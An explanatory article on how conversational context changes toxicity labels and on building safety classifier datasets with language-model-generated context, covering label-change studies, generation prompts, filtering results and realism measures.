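# Generated Conversational Context in Safety Training Data: Realism, Diversity, Label Quality and the Alternatives

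## What conversational context is and how often it changes a label

A safety classifier is a program that predicts whether a text is harmful. Forums and social networks use classifiers to check comments, and chatbot companies use them to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A classifier learns from training data, a large collection of texts that each have a label such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Most of these collections contain single messages without the surrounding conversation, and the people who labeled them usually did not see it either.

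Some messages are hard to label without the conversation around them. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) give the example of the reply "Keep the hell out" in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*. A moderator who sees only those four words will probably call them toxic. The reply is a helpful answer if the previous message asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie", but a hostile order if a newcomer had asked about joining a group.

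The *statement* is the message being judged. Its *context* is the messages before and after it, sometimes with a description of the situation and the speakers. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms for its dataset of social media posts. A statement's *parent* is the message it directly replies to. A *gold label* is a label from human raters used as the reference. A statement is *context-sensitive* if its label or score changes once raters see the context.

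Dataset builders get conversational context from three sources. Platform-sourced context is what real users wrote on a forum, a social network or a chatbot service. Human-written context is what people write on request, for example as paid writers or in a role play. Generated context is written by a language model. Whether context is worth the effort of obtaining it depends on how often it changes a judgement. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups measured this by having human raters judge real comments with and without the surrounding conversation. They all studied conversations between people, so their figures do not carry over directly to conversations with chatbots.

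### Rating comments with and without the conversation

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, picked 250 random comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. One group of crowd workers saw only the comments, while a separate group also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group rated every comment, and the researchers averaged and rounded their ratings into a yes-or-no label. The groups' labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine comments were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it, so the number labelled toxic rose from 11 to 16 when raters saw the context.

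Thirteen changed labels are weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval around 5.2% runs from about 3% to 9%, and a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur roughly a quarter of the time if context changed labels equally often in both directions. A larger collection in the same paper gives better evidence that context makes raters more likely to call a comment toxic. Raters called 59 of 10,000 comments toxic when they saw them alone, and 151 of another 10,000 when they saw the context. Because the two sets contained different comments, comparing them doesn't show how many individual labels context would change.

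Xenos and colleagues worked with Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments from news sites. The archive's original raters had seen each comment alone. The researchers took 10,000 of the comments and had five new raters judge each one with the parent in view. A comment's toxicity score was the share of its raters who called it toxic, and its context sensitivity was

δ = (score without context) − (score with context),

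so that a positive δ means the comment looked milder in context. For 66.1% of the comments the score did not move. It fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. One comment accused another reader of "innate bigotry and racism", and 70% of the raters who saw it alone called it toxic. None did after reading the parent, which said that immigrants had ruined their own country's environment and were coming to do the same again. In the other direction, "you are such a tattle tale" went from 37% to 80% when raters saw that it answered a jibe.

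These score changes overstate the effect of context. Xenos and colleagues describe ten original raters per comment, but in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) rebuilt the threads of 1.25 million comments from the archive and found that about two thirds of the comments had four raters. Four raters can only produce scores of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and five can only produce multiples of 20%. The two scales share only 0 and 100%, so when four raters are compared with five, any comment that split either group counts as changed. The yes-or-no labels are a better guide, and 5.3% of them changed, nearly the same rate as on Wikipedia.

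Scores fell overall, but also unevenly. Raters who saw each comment without its parent comment were 2.48 times as likely to judge a reply toxic if it answered a toxic comment rather than a harmless one. Yue and Vance put the figure at 3.36 for raters who saw the parent. That suggests seeing the parent led raters to clear replies of toxicity more readily in civil exchanges than in hostile ones.

The effect was larger on Twitter. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, took 8,018 tweets from an existing abuse dataset and recovered the messages that came before them. Crowd workers labelled the tweets with that context and, about three months later, workers from the same pool labelled them without it. Workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. Swearing accounts for much of the gap. The correlation between the presence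 of a profane word and an "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it, since the thread often showed friends joking.

Menini and colleagues also report that raters saw less abuse the longer the thread was, labelling 12% of tweets abusive after one earlier message and 6% after six or more. Their counts support a weaker claim, because tweets from long threads were already labelled abusive less often when shown alone (14%, against 20% for those with a single earlier message). Showing the thread lowered the share by about eight percentage points at every length.

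Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, went back to the same tweets to find out why the labels had changed. They counted 1,070 changes, about 13% of the tweets, and 81% of the changes ran from toxic to non-toxic. One of the authors then read all 1,070 cases and sorted them by cause:

- In 55% of the cases raters did need the context to judge the tweet.
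- In 31% they had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and the right label did not depend on the context.
- In 14% the tweet was unclear either way, so the choice of label was arbitrary.

This is one person's reading, and a second reader might judge some cases differently. Taken at face value, it lowers the rate of real context sensitivity on Twitter from 13% to about 7%. The Wikipedia and Civil Comments figures must contain some of the same noise, because two small groups of raters will disagree about a few comments even when they see the same text.

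The re-analysis also suggests which kinds of context change a label. In a sample of 250 changes, the context was neutral in 69% of the cases where it changed a tweet's label from toxic to non-toxic. For instance, a profane tweet praising mongooses was a reply to a news item about a man found inside a python. Tweets whose label changed to toxic more often followed something negative, usually about politics, and some were sarcastic in a way that was clear only from the thread.

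The highest rate of change comes from Reddit. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, had separate groups of raters sort 6,846 comments into hate, neutral and *counter speech*, meaning replies that challenge a hateful comment. "You're a sick person" looked like hate on its own. Under a crude sexual insult, raters took it as an objection to the insult. The abstract states that judgements change for most comments, but the paper's own figures imply about 38%, once each label is weighted by how common it is. What the parent mainly did was reveal counter speech. Its share rose from about 12% to 23%, while hate went from 25% to 28%. Of the comments that raters recognised as counter speech with the parent in view, 55% had looked neutral without it and 19% had looked hateful. (The paper's text describes these shifts the wrong way round, as though the comments became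 neutral when raters saw the parent.)

*Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) reports the most tightly controlled comparison. Ten experienced raters labelled 10,759 YouTube comments on videos about COVID-19, first in full threads and two weeks later as isolated comments in random order. The same ten people did both rounds, but nobody rated the same comment twice. Without context, the share of "acceptable" labels was 2.5 percentage points higher. The difference was sharpest for incitement to violence. In 62 pairings of one rater's label with another's, the comment was labelled violent in context and acceptable alone, and in 23 the reverse. Raters also agreed with one another slightly more when they had the thread, which is some evidence that context improves labels as well as changing them.

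### Why context pushes in different directions

| Study | Comments | Raters in the two conditions | Labels changed | Net effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 from Wikipedia, random | Separate groups | 5.2% | More toxic |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 from news sites, random | Separate projects on different platforms | 5.3% | Less toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets with earlier messages | Same pool of workers | 13% | Less abusive |
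| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 from Reddit, found by hate words | Separate groups | About 38% | More counter speech, slightly more hate |
| Ljubešić and colleagues | 10,759 from YouTube threads on COVID-19 | Same ten trained raters | No single figure | Slightly more hate speech |

Much of the difference between the Wikipedia and Twitter results arises because few of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic without context, only 11 of 250, compared with 1,472 tweets. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on abuse detection, presents the results as contrasting findings, but the rates are closer than they first appear. Among comments that looked harmless alone, context changed the label to toxic for about 4% on Wikipedia and about 3% on Twitter. Among those that looked toxic alone, it changed the label to harmless for four of the 11 on Wikipedia and about 59% on Twitter. If similar rates hold elsewhere,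 context will tend to increase the number of toxic labels in a collection where few comments look toxic and reduce it in one where many do.

The Reddit data do not fit that rule, since hate rose a little there from a high starting point. This is probably because of how Yu and colleagues found their comments. They searched for a list of hate words and kept a pair if either the parent or the reply contained one, so many of their replies answer something hateful. A reply that seems harmless by itself can be hateful in that position. An example is "A brick is more effective", written in reply to a wish to see a woman hit with a chair. Dataset builders have a reason to search by keyword. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, note that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% of English-language social media, so a random sample contains almost none. But with keyword searches, the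 measured rate of context sensitivity depends on the search terms as much as on the platform.

People are also rude in different ways on different platforms. Friends on Twitter swear at each other in fun, and a thread shows that they are friends. Wikipedia editors are mostly strangers arguing over work, and a hostile comment there can be as polite on its surface as "Great argument!", so readers need the previous comment to tell whether it is praise.

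The design of the rating task also affects how often context changes a label. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found in early trials that raters who received several earlier comments tended to ignore them all. They cut the context down to the parent comment and the title, and asked raters whether the parent was less, more or equally toxic. Raters had to read the parent to answer, though the question may also have made them look for hostility. On YouTube, the information that decided the label often lay further away than the parent. Both raters who saw "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" alone found it acceptable, while both who knew that the video showed the US president meeting members of Congress called it violent. A study that shows only the parent will miss such cases, so it probably undercounts context-sensitive statements.

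The fall in scores on Civil Comments is the hardest result to interpret. Ljubešić and colleagues object that its two sets of labels come from different projects and crowdsourcing platforms, and very likely from different people. If the newer raters were more lenient, scores would fall with or without a parent comment. Later citations have added to the confusion. Xenos and colleagues describe the fall they found as consistent with the 2020 Wikipedia study, which found a rise, and Ljubešić and colleagues cite Xenos and colleagues as having found more toxicity in context when they found less. Menini and colleagues did notice that their own result and the Wikipedia result point in opposite directions.

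### What it costs to find one context-sensitive comment

If 5.2% of comments are context-sensitive, raters have to judge about 19 real comments with and without context to find one (1 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 19.2). With three raters in each condition, that is about 115 judgements. Yu and colleagues paid their crowd workers five cents per judgement, so each context-sensitive comment would cost about $6 in wages, and a thousand would cost about $5,800. Trained raters cost far more. Balancing the two directions of change also raises the cost, because only 1.6% of the Wikipedia comments went from toxic to harmless, and finding one of those takes about 63 comments and 375 judgements. Some of the label changes will also be due to noise. If noise caused as large a share of the changes on Wikipedia as on Twitter, which is untested, finding one real case would take about 35 comments instead of 19.

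Ljubešić and colleagues report that rating a comment in context costs about the same as rating it alone, so a builder who only wants good labels for real conversations can show raters the thread and collect one set of judgements. Finding out which labels the context changed costs more, because it also requires a second set of judgements made without the thread.

Two methods shorten the search for context-sensitive comments. Selecting Reddit comments that contained hate words raised the yield to more than one in three. Xenos and colleagues trained a small language model to predict, from a comment alone, how much the parent comment would change its score. The 250 comments that the model selected from an archive of two million included clearly more context-sensitive ones than 250 random comments did. Both methods bias the collection towards what the word list or the model can already detect.

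Generating the context removes the need for a search, which is the strongest practical reason to do it. The builder starts from any statement that could be read two ways and has a language model write one conversation in which it is harmful and another in which it is not. Anuchitanukul and colleagues tried an early version, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write toxic context for harmless tweets. They labelled all 5,000 results as toxic without checking them one by one. They expected most of the labels to be right and hoped the wrong ones would do little harm to the classifier.

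In a collection like that, the context changes the label every time by design, but among random Wikipedia comments it did so only about one time in 19. This difference distorts any test that uses such data. If every statement in a dataset appears twice, once with a context that makes it harmful and once with a context that makes it harmless, a classifier that ignores context gives the same answer both times and is right exactly half the time. On the 250 Wikipedia comments, a classifier that reproduced the labels raters gave without seeing the context would match 94.8% of the labels given with it, so even perfect use of the context could add only 5.2 percentage points.

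In experiments with real comments, Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without the parent comment and found no evidence that it helped, which they attributed to the rarity of context-sensitive comments. Xenos and colleagues gave the parent to Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and its error fell visibly only on comments whose scores differed by at least 20 percentage points between raters who saw the parent and raters who did not. Yu and colleagues did find a significant benefit, on data where more than a third of the labels depended on the parent. *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) also reports substantial gains for four classifiers on pairs of tweets and replies. How much a classifier gains from context therefore depends heavily on how many context-sensitive statements the test contains, and the builder of a generated dataset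 chooses that number.

The 5% is small but not negligible, because context affects the labels of a much larger share of abusive or toxic comments. Vidgen and colleagues had raters read whole Reddit threads and record whether they needed the context for each label. Anuchitanukul and colleagues counted 1,410 abusive entries in that dataset for which raters needed context, which is 6% of all entries but about a third of the abusive ones. The difference is even greater in the Wikipedia sample, where nine of the 16 comments that raters called toxic in context had looked harmless alone. The classifier that matches 94.8% of the labels would therefore miss more than half of the toxic comments.

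## How to generate context with a language model

To generate context, a builder first chooses the statements, then decides what a context should contain and writes a prompt, usually with a few worked examples. A language model, the *generator*, writes one or several contexts for each statement. People check the results, the builder discards the failures, and raters label what remains. Suvarna and colleagues followed all of these steps for *ModelCitizens* in 2025 and published their prompts, so readers can trace how some of their choices affected the data.

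### Choosing the statements

Language models wrote both the statements and the contexts in *ModelCitizens*. The statements come from *ToxiGen*, for which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, write 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups. They wanted hateful sentences that keyword searches miss because they contain no slurs or swear words, and harmless sentences about the same groups. For each group they collected examples of both kinds, showed GPT-3 a few of one kind at a time, and kept the similar sentence it wrote next. About 98% of the results contain no profanity. This makes them useful for studying context, because no single word determines the label.

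Each sentence's label records only which kind of example GPT-3 was given, and the toxic labels are unreliable. Hartvigsen and colleagues had raters check 125 sentences from their main method. The raters agreed with the label for 95.2% of the sentences meant to be harmless, but only 67.7% of those meant to be toxic. For a second method, which steered GPT-3 towards wording that would fool a toxicity classifier, raters found only 40.3% of the supposedly toxic sentences toxic. Newer generators seem to be better at producing harmful text when asked. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), raters correctly distinguished generated harmful comments from harmless ones 88.8% of the time on average, and 96% of the time by majority vote.

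Suvarna and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using only the roughly 8,900 ToxiGen sentences that human raters had already checked. About 5,000 of those concerned the eight groups they studied: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then selected the well-formed and informative sentences, and the researchers balanced toxic and non-toxic ones, which left 2,520. It is unclear what counted as informative, because the prompt printed for this step is the one the paper uses elsewhere to classify harm, probably a copying error.

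Machine-written statements such as ToxiGen's have no original conversation, because nobody ever posted them. A builder who starts from ToxiGen therefore can't compare each generated parent with a real one, as they could with real comments. This drawback has little to do with style, since most raters took 90.5% of a sample of 792 ToxiGen sentences for human writing.

### Deciding what the context contains

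For *ModelCitizens*, GPT-4o wrote a short Reddit thread around each statement, with a title, an opening post, the statement as a comment and at least one reply. Raters then saw the statement between an earlier message and a later one, much as a moderator would.

*COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses short descriptions of the context instead of surrounding messages. Each gives the situation in two to eight words, the identity of the speaker and the identity of the listener. For example, "Wow, your English is really good!" is harmless when a teacher says it to a student after an oral exam in a language class, but it is a slight when a white speaker says it to a non-white colleague at work. Such descriptions suit remarks whose offence depends on who is talking to whom. However, a forum moderator often doesn't know the speaker's race or job, so a classifier trained on these descriptions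 may rely on information that the platform cannot supply.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) built *CASE-Bench* by taking 450 potentially harmful requests from an existing benchmark and describing the circumstances in which a chatbot might receive each one. They borrowed their categories from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the sender, the recipient and the terms of the exchange. The chatbot is the sender, described by its kind of service and platform. The user is the recipient, described by type and background. The terms cover the purpose of the conversation, its confidentiality and who is accountable for it. When Sun and colleagues gave three language models different subsets of these fields, the description of the user influenced the models' safety judgements most. It is also the easiest field for a user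 to lie about, so Sun and colleagues assume that someone has verified the context, such as a company that controls who can log in.

*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) generates a different kind of context, namely the background information a reader needs to catch an allusion in a post. This can help a classifier recognise veiled hate, but it doesn't place the post in a different conversation, so it cannot show how the same words change from harmful to harmless.

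All these designs fix the statement and generate something around it, but a model can instead generate the whole dialogue. The everyday conversations in *Multi-SFT* (2026), a collection of multilingual training data, follow a recipe from an older dataset, SODA. A model expands a simple fact about social life into a short story, which then becomes the prompt for a dialogue. For safety data, the starting point can be a moderation policy. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), a model turned a policy into personas and scenarios, then wrote chatbot dialogues for each combination, some that should be blocked and some that should be allowed. The researchers planned up to 60,000 dialogues. The model produced about 53,000, and about 47,000 remained after it graded them and the researchers filtered out failures. Researchers can also assign roles in a group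 chat, as Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2025) did in *SynBullying*.

A dialogue that one model writes from start to finish is usually coherent, because the model does not have to fit in a sentence from elsewhere. But each harmful message then appears in only one conversation, so nobody can tell whether the context or the wording made it harmful. Writing different conversations around the same fixed statement is better for training a classifier to use context, although it makes the conversations somewhat less natural.

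### Writing the prompt and its examples

A *neutral* prompt is a request for a context in which someone might plausibly make the statement. A *label-directed* prompt also specifies whether the context should make the statement harmful or harmless.

Zhou and colleagues used a neutral prompt for their main dataset. They took 13,000 ToxiGen statements tagged as offensive and wrote 50 statement-context pairs by hand as examples. For each ToxiGen statement, they put five randomly chosen examples into the prompt and had GPT-3.5 write three contexts. Choosing at random keeps the model from imitating the same few examples. They asked for three contexts partly to guard against bias, since a single context would have reflected only the first association the model produced. The dataset has 32,582 entries for 11,648 different statements.

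Suvarna and colleagues used two label-directed prompts to generate one harmful context and one benign context for each statement. The first prompt asks for a hostile or conspiratorial thread that reinforces the statement. The second asks for a neutral or constructive discussion and suggests treating the statement as a common misconception, exploring why people believe it, or attributing it to a character in a story. Each prompt contains one worked example, and both examples use the sentence "Immigrants are taking all our jobs."

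Both prompts also forbid the generator to change the statement. This rule is necessary for a fair comparison, but it makes the benign version harder to write. People who quote a misconception normally mark it as a quotation, with words such as "people keep saying that". The generator may not add those words to the statement, so it has to put them in the post above. In one example from the dataset, the statement is "All asians love kung fu movies." The opening post asks whether this is true, the statement follows as a bare assertion, and a reply talks enthusiastically about kung fu films. The conversation is slightly unnatural because the commenter answers the question by repeating the claim.

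A more serious problem with the worked example in the benign prompt is that the commenter makes the same claim as in the hostile version. The original poster blames corporations, not immigrants, for lost jobs. The commenter then says immigrants are taking all the jobs, and a reply calls this a myth. The thread is civil, but raters who judge the statement rather than the discussion around it could reasonably call it toxic in both versions. A prompt for harmless contexts should therefore specify what the speaker means by the statement, as well as how politely everyone else behaves.

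Neutral prompts avoid this problem but rarely produce contrasts, because if a sentence usually sounds offensive, the model will most likely generate contexts in which it is offensive. Label-directed prompts produce the contrasts, but traces of the intended label may end up in the wording of the context.

### Choosing a generator, and what generators refuse to write

Suvarna and colleagues used one generator, as did Zhou and colleagues. Others have used several, because each model has its own habits. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, found that GPT-4o toned down bullying while xAI's Grok exaggerated it. The pipeline in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes a benchmark for safety filters, picks one of three models at random for each new text. The random choice matters as much as the number of models, because if one model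 wrote all the harmful contexts and another all the benign ones, a classifier could learn to detect which model wrote a text instead of whether it is harmful.

Models also sometimes refuse to write harmful dialogue. They are most likely to refuse the most severe content, so a classifier trained on the remaining conversations will have seen few examples of it. Builders can at least count outright refusals and report them by category of harm, so that users of the dataset know which categories are underrepresented.

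It is harder to notice when a generator writes something milder than the prompt specified. For *CASE-Bench*, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o write two contexts for each of 450 requests, a "safe" one in which a chatbot should answer and one in which it should refuse. For the safe contexts, GPT-4o often changed the request into a harmless one and described circumstances that fitted the new request. The output still followed the required format and looked complete.

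The failure showed up in ratings that Sun and colleagues collected from more than 2,000 crowd workers. Twenty-one workers judged each request in each condition: without context, with GPT-4o's two contexts, and with two contexts that the researchers revised by hand. The table shows how much the share of raters who thought the chatbot should respond changed when context was added. The *z* statistic expresses this change in standard errors, and a positive value means that raters were more willing to allow a response with the context than without it.

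| Context | z, compared with no context |
|---|---|
| Safe, written by GPT-4o | −7.83 |
| Safe, revised by hand | +21.95 |
| Unsafe, written by GPT-4o | −22.17 |
| Unsafe, revised by hand | −31.18 |

GPT-4o's safe contexts were meant to make raters more willing to let the chatbot answer, but they made raters less willing. Two researchers revised every context and replaced most with their own, so the final dataset is mostly human writing in a format that a model helped to fill in. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may soften requests less often. Any generator is still worth testing the same way, by having people rate a sample of statements with and without the new contexts and checking whether the ratings move in the intended direction.

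### Checking the contexts and discarding failures

For each statement, Suvarna and colleagues asked members of the targeted group to check the contexts. According to the instructions, a context should read naturally, like a real Reddit thread, and be plausible given the statement and the group. The printed form combines both qualities in one question with three answers, from very unrealistic or implausible to very realistic or plausible.

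There were 5,040 contexts to check, two for each of the 2,520 statements. The researchers kept 4,302 (85.4%) and discarded 738. The paper's main text gives the share of high-quality contexts as 86% and the appendix gives it as 85%, which is slightly closer to the count. Adding the 2,520 statements without context brings the dataset to 6,822 posts.

Discarding the 738 contexts also broke up some of the pairs. Between 1,782 and 2,151 statements (71% to 85%) still have both a harmful and a benign context, depending on how often both of a statement's contexts were discarded. Only these statements allow the comparison that the two prompts were meant to create. The paper gives a single pass rate for both kinds of context, so it is unclear whether raters rejected more of the hostile threads or more of the benign ones.

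*COBRA Frames* reports a similar result. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 500 statement-context pairs and had three raters judge how plausible the situation, speaker and listener were in each one. At least two of the three found the context plausible in 92% of cases, and only 1% of the pairs were completely implausible or gibberish. The researchers did not use these ratings to clean the other 32,000 or so entries. They also deliberately kept some contexts that raters thought unlikely but possible, such as a mayor declaring in public that Black people are not human.

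The mayor example shows why "plausible" is a weaker test than "typical of real conversations". Raters who check plausibility decide whether a single context could happen. Almost any context passes, particularly when the rater has already accepted that somebody made an offensive remark and only has to decide where. Typicality is a property of the whole collection. If a generator set every insult in an office, each scene might be believable, but the collection would still be a poor picture of how people insult each other. Detecting this requires comparing the collection with a sample of real conversations, which neither check did. ToxiGen's 90.5% has the same limitation, because a sentence can pass for human writing even if people seldom write such sentences.

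A context can also be plausible without changing the label. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately on a smaller *counterfactual* set, in which each statement has one context that makes it offensive and one that makes it harmless. Many ToxiGen sentences are hard to excuse in any setting, so they instead took 1,000 statements from a website where people report microaggressions, small slights that the speaker may not intend. Many of these can pass for compliments or advice. They wrote 50 examples by hand, each with both contexts, and again included five at a time in the prompt to GPT-3.5. The model failed to write a harmless context for 18 statements, which left 982 triples of a statement and its two contexts.

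Three raters judged how offensive each statement was in each of its contexts. Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs of a statement and one context on which all three agreed. The 982 triples, each a statement with two contexts, contained 1,964 pairs, of which 344 (17.5%) were kept. Elsewhere the paper gives the size of the filtered set as 172, which fits 172 statements with two contexts each.

The 17.5% survival rate reflects a much stricter standard than the 92% rate, because all six ratings of a triple had to come out as intended. If each rating independently had a 75% chance of doing so, about 18% of the triples would pass (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.178). Many of the discarded contexts were probably decent, but reasonable people disagreed about them. Even at this rate, generation saves work. Rating 982 triples took 5,892 judgements of offensiveness, or about 34 for each statement that survived. Each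 context-sensitive Wikipedia comment took about 115, despite having to meet a looser standard.

Having the generator check its own contexts would save money, but the checks can be very inaccurate. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 classify the 344 pairs in the counterfactual set, it was right 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. It correctly labelled nearly every offensive case, but its scores imply that it also labelled about 153 of the 172 harmless cases as offensive, even though GPT-3.5 had generated those contexts to be harmless and three people had agreed that they were. Using it as a filter would have removed most of the good harmless contexts.

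Among the surviving contexts, about 28% of those that made a statement more offensive were set in a workplace, judging by keywords, compared with 6% of those that made it less offensive. Family settings accounted for 3% and 11%, respectively. Some of this difference is realistic, because people forgive more from relatives than from colleagues. Still, the mention of an office gives a classifier strong evidence about the label, even without the statement.

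### Labelling what remains

After the checks, Suvarna and colleagues had people label whether each statement was harmful in context. They could have taken the labels from the prompts, as Hartvigsen and colleagues had done with ToxiGen. They recruited 828 raters in the United States. Each post had three *ingroup* raters, who belonged to the group the post was about, and three *outgroup* raters, who did not. Raters scored toxicity from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. The bare statements were rated first, then the posts with context. Suvarna and colleagues used the ingroup scores as gold labels, reasoning that the people a remark targets are the best judges of whether it harms them.

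Ingroup and outgroup raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and outgroup raters more often saw toxicity where ingroup raters saw none. For posts about Asian people, outgroup raters more often missed harm that ingroup raters noticed. Adding generated context reduced disagreement for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. In the YouTube study by Ljubešić and colleagues, raters agreed slightly more when they saw the real thread. The two studies measure agreement differently, so the contrast is only suggestive, but generated context does not seem to reduce disagreement reliably.

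Context changed the labels differently for different groups. Posts about Muslims, Black people and women were labeled toxic more often when raters saw them in context, while posts about Asian, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+ and Mexican people were labeled toxic less often. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that context can sometimes expose harm that raters had overlooked and sometimes correct oversensitivity. That may be right, but the direction of the change also depends on how the dataset was made. GPT-4o initially wrote two contexts for each post, one meant to make it worse and one meant to make it better. The net change for a group therefore reflects how convincing each kind of context was and which contexts passed the check, as well as how people read remarks about that group.

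Raters called 40.0% of the 2,520 bare statements toxic and 40.0% of the 4,302 posts with context. These overall shares can't show whether context changed the ratings. Most statements appear twice in the second set, once with a hostile context and once with a benign one, and some may not appear there at all. If hostile contexts pushed ratings one way and benign contexts the other, much of the effect would probably cancel out. The shares could also match because context changed nothing. Telling these possibilities apart would require separate shares of toxic labels for the hostile and benign threads.

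Suvarna and colleagues then trained two classifiers on the labelled posts. They acknowledge that using language models affected the quality and realism of the contexts, and that a message or two on either side of a statement cannot capture the range of situations moderators face. They used a model because of the limits of human annotation. For future datasets, they recommend taking examples from real platforms or having people write the context.

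## How closely generated conversations match real ones

Raters in the plausibility checks for *ModelCitizens* and *COBRA Frames* judged contexts one at a time, so the checks cannot show whether either collection as a whole resembles real conversations.

*Realism* here means how closely generated conversations match real ones on measurable features. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes how a generated set can fail by containing behaviour that real people rarely show or by lacking behaviour that they do show. Someone who reads the conversations one at a time may notice odd behaviour but is unlikely to notice missing behaviour, since no single conversation has to contain everything.

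Builders also need to read individual conversations, because a generated set can match real conversations on every average and still include dialogues that contradict themselves or statements that make no sense in context.

### Measuring the distance between two sets

The simplest features have a few categories, such as the message writer's role. The table shows the share of messages by role in two sets of bullying chats, one written by teenagers and one by GPT-4o. The figures are from *SynBullying*, rounded to whole percentages.

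| Role | Teenagers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 16% | 15% |
| Victim's supporters | 29% | 43% |
| Bullies | 29% | 18% |
| Bullies' supporters | 26% | 24% |

The *total variation distance* between two such distributions, P and Q, is half the sum of the differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)| = ½ (1 + 14 + 11 + 2) = 14 percentage points.

Of every 100 GPT-4o messages, 14 would need a different role for the shares to match. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 100 points for distributions that share no categories.

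The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, M. Here M is 15.5%, 36%, 23.5% and 25%. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/M(i)), which grows as P moves away from M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

For the teenagers,

KL(P‖M) = 0.16 ln(0.16/0.155) + 0.29 ln(0.29/0.36) + 0.29 ln(0.29/0.235) + 0.26 ln(0.26/0.25) ≈ 0.0136.

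The same sum for GPT-4o gives a divergence of about 0.014. With the natural logarithms used here, the divergence can range from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.693.

A divergence of 0.014 looks negligible on that scale, even though the bullies' share of the conversation fell from 29% to 18%. This is because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences when they are small, so halving every difference cuts it to about a quarter. Total variation is easier to interpret. For quantities such as word counts, researchers often use the *Wasserstein distance*, the average amount the values in one set would have to shift to reproduce the other set's distribution.

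These distances are useful only if they measure the right thing. For example, comparing how swearing is divided among the roles ignores how much swearing there is. If every role in the generated chats swore ten times as often as the same role in the teenagers' chats, the distance would still be zero.

### Bullying chats between teenagers

Kazemi and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison for conversations between people. They compared generated chats with ten WhatsApp chats, totaling 2,192 messages, in which teenagers acted out bullying in assigned roles. The generated chats come from *SynBullying*, with 40 each by GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and xAI's Grok-2. The models worked from the same four scenarios as the teenagers. In one, a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet performance, and in another, a video of a student dancing awkwardly spreads online. The researchers specified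 eleven characters in the prompt (one victim, two bullies, and four supporters on each side), presented the task as research and asked for profanity. When a model refused, they sent the prompt again.

The models divided messages among the roles much as the teenagers did. The divergence between generated and real role shares was 0.001 for Grok, 0.002 for Llama and 0.014 for GPT. GPT's bullies wrote 18% of the messages, the share two of eleven characters would have if everyone wrote equally often.

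How the characters spoke matched much less well. The table combines figures from the two papers.

| Measure | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that a classifier scored as toxic | 19.2% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 39.8% |
| Profane words per 100 tokens | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.36 |
| Tokens (words and punctuation marks) per message | 8.3 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Victim's supporters: apologies and defences | 24.7% | 71.0% | 80.7% | 99.1% |
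| Victim's supporters: jokes | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Raters' score for social realism (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.36 | 4.04 |

Grok's bullies had a profanity rate of 37.64%, compared with 8.73% for the teenagers' bullies and 8.91% for Llama's. Kazemi and colleagues define this rate as profane words per 100 tokens, but that can't be right, because the teenagers' overall rate of 0.78 would then be lower than the rate for every role in their chats, the lowest of which is 1.71%. The figures make sense as the share of messages that contain a profane word. Grok's messages were about twice as long as the teenagers', so each had more chances to include one. Per token, Grok's conversations had about 1.7 times as much profanity as the teenagers' overall, which is still an exaggeration but a smaller one than the comparison between bullies suggests.

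The profanity results also show that a model can have a low divergence without matching the amount of swearing. Grok had the lowest divergence from the teenagers (0.0068, against 0.0277 for GPT and 0.0320 for Llama) because it divided the swearing among the roles in similar proportions. The paper's text nevertheless calls GPT the closest match. Neither model is close in the amount of swearing, and GPT's characters hardly swear at all.

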